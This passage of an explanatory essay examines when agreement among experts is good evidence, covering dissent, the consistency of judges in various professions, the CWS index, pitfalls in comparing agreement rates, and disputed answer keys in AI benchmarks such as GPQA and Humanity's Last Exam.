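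Alvin Goldman, whose work Miller discusses, argues that once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second expert's endorsement adds support only to the extent that she would be more likely to give it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose she would agree with the first expert 90% of the time when he is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong. Her agreement then triples the odds that he is right. Agreement from loyal followers who would agree either way leaves the odds unchanged, however many of them there are.

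### Can a few dissenters strengthen a consensus?

If experts tend to follow one another, complete agreement can be weaker evidence than agreement with a few exceptions. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that this is often true for people who can't judge the evidence themselves. He cites research showing that the pressure to conform is strongest when a majority is unanimous and drops sharply once anyone dissents. His example of conformity is N-rays, a form of radiation that the eminent physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered in the early 20th century. Several other French physicists then reported observing N-rays, which don't exist.

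Unanimous agreement can be weaker evidence for a theory than agreement with a few dissenters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a theory is as likely to be true as false, and 50 experts have judged it. There is a 70% chance that they judged independently, in which case each accepts a true theory with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.3. There is a 30% chance that they all followed an early majority, which is right three times out of four. If all 50 accept the theory, it has about a 79% chance of being true, because unanimity is much more common among followers. If 47 accept it and 3 don't, they must have judged independently, and the theory is almost certainly true.

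The example exaggerates the benefit of dissent because it allows only two extremes. It also leaves out mistakes caused by shared evidence. If all 50 experts work independently but rely on the same faulty instrument, each might accept a false theory with probability 0.95. A result of 47 to 3 would then be just as likely for a false theory as for a true one. A few dissenters suggest that the others didn't simply conform, but they don't show that the evidence was sound.

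Dellsén limits his claim to theories on which outsiders have some reason to think experts could be wrong. A few geographers who denied that the Earth is round would not make its shape more certain. The argument is also weak for raters who never see one another's answers, since they have no majority to follow. It applies better to appeal judges or a panel of doctors who talk before they vote.

In his other paper, Dellsén argues that experts' disagreements about one theory can support their consensus on another in the same field. A group that argues about many things probably doesn't reach agreement easily, so when it does agree, the evidence is more likely to justify the conclusion. By this reasoning, the geneticists of 1956 may have weakened their own case, because readers who knew how much the panel had argued about safe doses would have had more reason to trust the points on which its members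 really agreed.

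## Can agreement rates rank domains by how checkable they are?

Psychologists have compared how closely members of different professions agree, mainly to find out which professions have real experts. Weather forecasters come out near the top and stockbrokers near the bottom. These figures are weak evidence for ranking whole fields by how easily their judgments can be checked, because each figure comes from particular tasks, cases and people.

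### Einhorn's condition

In a 1974 paper, Hillel Einhorn argued that people must agree with other experts, among other conditions, to count as experts themselves. Suppose two appraisers say that the same ring would sell for £200 and £2,000. At most one is right, so at least one is badly wrong and can't be much of an expert. This argument works only if there is a right answer. If the appraisers disagreed about which of two rings was prettier, that wouldn't count against the expertise of either.

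Einhorn's condition can also exclude the best judge in a field. A pathologist who recognises a new disease before her colleagues will disagree with all of them for a while.

Agreement may be necessary for expertise, but it isn't sufficient, as Einhorn's own earlier research shows. In his 1972 study, a leading specialist in Hodgkin's disease (a cancer of the lymphatic system) and two assistants rated biopsies for overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, although the individual features they recorded helped predict survival. Severity isn't quite the same as expected survival, but even if the raters had agreed perfectly on severity, a patient could have learned very little from their ratings about how long she would live.

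### Comparing professions

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why psychologists held opposite views of experts. Those who studied decisions found that experts made serious errors, while those who studied thinking found experts superior to novices in almost every way. He noticed that the first group had mostly chosen fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and the second had chosen fields whose problems stay the same, such as physics.

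In a 2001 chapter, Shanteau compared how closely experts in various professions agreed with one another and with themselves. In *Expertise*, Feldon also reports some of the self-consistency figures.

| Profession | Correlation between two experts | Correlation between one expert's repeated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pathologists | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Livestock judges | 0.50 | 0.96 |
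| Stockbrokers | Below 0.40 | About 0.40 |

Clinical psychologists' judgments also correlated with one another at less than 0.40. Auditors agreed more, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.76 in three studies of different tasks. One of Shanteau's students found that the correlation rose with experience, from 0.66 among 11 accounting students to 0.76 among 10 senior auditors and 0.83 among 10 partners. The partners may have learned to judge more accurately, or they may have picked up the same habits.

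Pathologists and livestock judges look similar if we compare only the first column. But livestock judges almost always repeat their own scores, so carelessness can't explain why they disagree. Removing each judge's inconsistency would raise the correlation between two judges only from 0.50 to about 0.50/0.96, or 0.52. They seem to have stable but different ideas of what makes a good animal. Stockbrokers are so inconsistent that this alone might explain why they disagree.

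By these figures, one pathologist's judgments correlate more closely with another's than with her own earlier ones. That shouldn't happen if the two are equally consistent and their errors are independent. Either the figures are imprecise or they come from different judgments.

Feldon describes two ways to interpret low reliability. Shanteau doesn't think it rules out expertise, because experts may see several good ways to reach a goal, or may have to use personal judgment where their field's knowledge has gaps. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued instead that expertise exists only where training and experience make people more reliable and more successful. He concluded that clinical psychology failed this test, because licensed therapists helped their clients no more than laypeople with minimal training did.

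Robert Ashton's *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012) compared wine judging with medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In all seven fields, judges agreed with themselves more than with one another. Wine judges were on average substantially worse than the others on both kinds of agreement, and Ashton found little reason to call them experts. But individual judges varied enormously in every field, so a profession's average is a poor guide to any particular member.

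### Why would checkable work produce agreement?

The best argument for ranking fields by agreement is that people whose judgments are checked often learn the same right answers. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that experience produces expertise only when a task is predictable and people quickly get accurate feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether she was right. After a few thousand forecasts, she and her colleagues should have learned much the same lessons.

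*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) gives another example, from horse racing. Across 19,396 observations, the winning chances implied by bettors' wagers correlated almost perfectly with how often the horses won. Bettors get prompt feedback and lose money when they are wrong. By contrast, an ecologist who estimates a species' extinction risk may retire before anyone can check the estimate.

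Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also use task characteristics to explain why skill varies between fields. If they are right, we might expect high agreement wherever checks are frequent.

Agreement can also be high when judgments are not checked often. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) cites correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. Sports forecasters get results every week, but economic modellers may wait years and still argue about what caused the outcome. Both groups can agree closely because they use the same published statistics.

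Agreement can also differ between fields simply because raters' cues overlap more in some fields than in others. In the earlier example of two auditors, the cues correlated at 0.8 and the auditors' estimates at 0.72. If the cues had correlated at only 0.3, the estimates of equally consistent auditors would have correlated at 0.27, but that wouldn't have made their work any harder to check.

### Consistency instead of consensus

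Weiss and Shanteau objected to using agreement as a test of expertise because people can agree on poor answers. They proposed an index called CWS, after William Cochran, David Weiss and James Shanteau, that needs only one rater and no answer key. A good rater should give different scores to different items (discrimination) and similar scores to the same item on different occasions (consistency). Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, define the index as

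$$CWS = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

For numerical scores, they measure the two parts with mean squares, a standard way of comparing variation in statistics. If a rater scores $k$ items $n$ times each, then

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{n}{k-1}\sum_i(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y})^2, \qquad \text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{k(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_t(y_{it}-\bar{y}_i)^2$$

where $y_{it}$ is the score for item $i$ on occasion $t$, $\bar{y}_i$ is the item's average and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the scores.

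Suppose three livestock judges each score the same three pigs twice, out of 10.

| | Pig 1 | Pig 2 | Pig 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2, 4 | 5, 7 | 8, 10 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Judge B | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 6, 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge C | 8, 10 | 5, 7 | 2, 4 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

Judge B's repeated scores vary as much as Judge A's, but B hardly distinguishes between the pigs. A ratio near 1 is typical of someone who scores at random. Judge C has the same CWS as Judge A but ranks the pigs in the opposite order, so at least one of them is badly wrong, and the index doesn't show which.

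Weiss and colleagues accept that a high CWS doesn't guarantee correct judgments. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer, who might read every birth chart by the same elaborate rules. She would then distinguish clearly between clients and give the same chart the same reading every time, without predicting anything.

Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, with each problem appearing twice, and twelve experienced golfers putted from nine positions. The researchers ranked the participants once by CWS and once by how close their answers or putts came to the target. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The results are encouraging for a measure that doesn't use the right answers, although both groups were small.

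But consensus, the measure CWS was meant to improve on, did well in the same experiments. When the researchers ranked participants by how close they came to the group's average response, the ranking correlated highly with accuracy in both tasks. That may be because individual students and golfers make different mistakes, which largely cancel out in the average. The average would have been a worse guide if most of the students had used the same faulty shortcut, such as rounding every number down before multiplying.

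Other evidence for CWS comes from comparing people whose skill levels researchers thought they already knew. Experts scored higher than novices in medicine, auditing and personnel selection, and scores in a simulation of air traffic control fell as the number of planes rose. Weiss and colleagues admit that this reasoning is circular, because somebody must first decide who the experts are.

CWS can't rank fields any better than agreement can. With $n$ scores per item, the ICC for one rater's repeated scores is

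$$\frac{CWS-1}{CWS+n-1}$$

so Judge A's CWS of 9 is equivalent to a self-agreement ICC of 0.80. Like any ICC, the index depends on how much the items differ.

### A misleading league table

Published agreement rates are even harder to compare than Shanteau's correlations. The table below ranks four kinds of judgment from earlier sections by the percentages researchers reported.

| Judgment | Reported agreement | What the figure measures |
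|---|---|---|
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 81% | Agreement between people, leaving out ties |
| Does a chatbot's medical answer meet a criterion? | 77.5% | Cases in which the physicians didn't split |
| Should NeurIPS accept this paper? | 77.0% | Two committees' decisions in 2021 |
| What does this breast biopsy show? | 75.3% | Agreement with an expert panel's consensus |

These figures would rank the choice between two chatbot answers as more checkable than a biopsy diagnosis, partly because the biopsies had four possible diagnoses, while the other judgments had two possible answers once ties were left out. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which adjusts for the number of possible answers, reverses that order, at 0.67 for the biopsies and 0.62 for the chatbot answers. For the NeurIPS committees, Cohen's kappa is only 0.34, compared with 0.54 on the Brennan–Prediger coefficient,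 because both committees rejected most papers and so would often agree by chance.

The biopsy and chatbot studies would still differ in other ways if they used the same coefficient. The biopsy study included far more atypia than pathologists normally see, while the chatbot comparisons included some very weak models whose answers were easy to reject. Most people who compared the chatbots were graduate students, and a panel of professional editors might have agreed more or less often. The biopsy figure also isn't a rate of agreement between two independent raters.

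Two agreement rates are reasonably comparable only if the researchers used the same coefficient and gave raters a similar number of possible answers, and if the balance between those answers was similar. The items should cover a similar range of difficulty for their kind of work, and the raters should be equally qualified for that work and equally independent. Hardly any pair of published rates from different fields meets all these conditions.

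### Types of question within a field

Even if researchers met those conditions, the average for a field would hide large differences between the questions its members answer. In the DSM-5 trials, kappa ranged from about 0 for mixed anxiety-depressive disorder to 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder. That range is wider than the gap between the average kappa for journal reviewers (0.17) and the kappa for a group of experts reading amyloid scans (0.83).

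Agreement also varies within other fields. Two pathologists agreed on 89% of invasive cancers but only 43% of cases of atypia. Forum AI's experts had an alpha of 0.83 for types of news source but 0.39 for factual claims.

Grading types of question is therefore more sensible than grading whole fields. A type of question is defined by what the raters must decide, the answers they can give, the evidence they see and the kind of items they judge. Psychiatry is too broad to grade, but a study could measure how well raters agree on whether an adult has PTSD, based on an interview at a veterans' hospital. The result may not apply to patients elsewhere, since kappas in the DSM-5 trials varied widely between centres.

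### Certifying exam questions

David Rein and colleagues used agreement between specialists to test whether individual exam questions have objective answers. Their AI benchmark, GPQA, released in 2023, has 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. If a second specialist independently reached the writer's answer, the researchers took this as evidence that the question had a correct answer.

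The specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, even though they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The gap between the two groups shows that the specialists were using knowledge of their subject.

GPQA also examined why specialists had missed the writer's answer. Their score rises to 74% if we leave out clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. A specialist who can point to the step where she went wrong gives better evidence that the official answer is right than one who merely picks the same option. However, someone who has just seen the official answer may accept it too readily. The remaining 26% could include flawed questions as well as sound ones that the second specialist couldn't answer.

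The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a larger test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, in January 2025. Each of its 2,500 questions was supposed to have a single, unambiguous answer that people could verify. But reviewers did not have to check a question writer's full reasoning if doing so would take more than about five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, estimated that published evidence conflicted with the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's creators later had experts review biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%. The two figures come from different methods, and a disputed official answer is not necessarily wrong.

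One disputed question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, which physicists first made that year and which lasts less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and may not behave like a noble gas either. The question is short, but its wording allows several readings, so chemists could agree on every fact about oganesson and still disagree about whether it is the right answer.

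The exam includes only questions that leading AI models failed, which may have made wrong official answers more common. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong official answers and the models fail all of these, but they fail only 20% of the sound questions. Out of every 100 submissions, 5 faulty questions and 19 sound ones would be included, so about 21% of the exam's questions would be faulty.

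Both tests cover biology and chemistry, so we can't judge which answers to trust by field alone. It matters more whether qualified people reached an answer independently and could then explain any mistakes.

### How to grade a type of question

A research team can learn much more about how checkable a type of question is by collecting several kinds of evidence.

1. **Fix the question.** The team should write down the exact wording, the allowed answers and what raters will see. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* recommends asking for numbers instead of phrases such as "very unlikely", which one expert may take to mean 10% and another 30%.
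2. **Sample items of varying difficulty.** People who won't rate the items can sort them in advance into clear and borderline cases. If the team sorted them afterwards by how often the raters disagreed, it would be bound to find more disagreement on the borderline ones.
3. **Use independent raters.** They should not see one another's answers, and should ideally have trained in different places. Job titles and years of experience are poor predictors of how well people judge uncertain matters, so the team should test raters on known answers if there are any.
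4. **Repeat some items.** Enough time should pass between the two ratings for raters to forget their first answers.
5. **Vary the information.** Some raters should judge the same items with more context or a clearer statement of the question.
6. **Compare answers with outcomes.** The team should check a random sample that includes items on which everyone agreed, since those may hide shared errors.
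7. **Report the results separately.** A single combined score would hide the differences that the earlier steps were designed to find.

Suppose a team measures agreement between raters on two types of question. Junior doctors decide whether a wrist X-ray shows a fracture, and poetry editors decide whether a magazine should print a poem. In both cases the answer is yes about half the time, and two raters agree on 74% of items, so kappa is about 0.48 for each.

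| | Wrist X-rays | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree on all items | 74% | 74% |
| They agree on clear cases | 92% | 80% |
| They agree on borderline cases | 56% | 68% |
| A rater repeats her own answer | 78% | 95% |
| Two raters agree when they have more information | 90% | 76% |
| A rater's answer matches the outcome | 82% | No outcome |
| When two raters agree, their answer matches the outcome | 93% | No outcome |

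For the doctors, the extra information is a second X-ray from another angle, and the outcome is the result of a later CT scan. Their disagreement comes mostly from inconsistency and missing information. The hospital could reduce it by routinely taking the second X-ray and could order a CT scan when two doctors still disagree.

The extra information for the editors is a description of the magazine and its readers. It hardly changes how often they agree, and they nearly always repeat their own decisions months later. Like the livestock judges, they seem to have stable but different standards. A larger panel would give the magazine a more predictable majority, but nothing in the table is evidence that the majority would be right about the poems. The team could count how many readers liked each published poem, but that would answer a different question and leave out the poems the magazine rejected.

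Comparing the doctors' answers with outcomes also tests whether the doctors make the same mistakes. If half the X-rays are clear and half are borderline, the two agreement rates and the formula for independent errors imply that a doctor will be right about 82% of the time, which matches the CT scans. If the scans had confirmed only 65% of the doctors' answers, the doctors would probably have been making many of the same mistakes, and the rest of the table would not have shown this.

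These differences are easy to miss in a small study. If the team repeats 100 items of each type, the 17-point gap in self-agreement is about 3.6 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 20, the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Even with all this evidence, the order of the two questions depends on what the team wants to know. The team would put the poetry question first if it wants raters who will repeat their decisions, and the X-ray question first if it wants to find out who was right.
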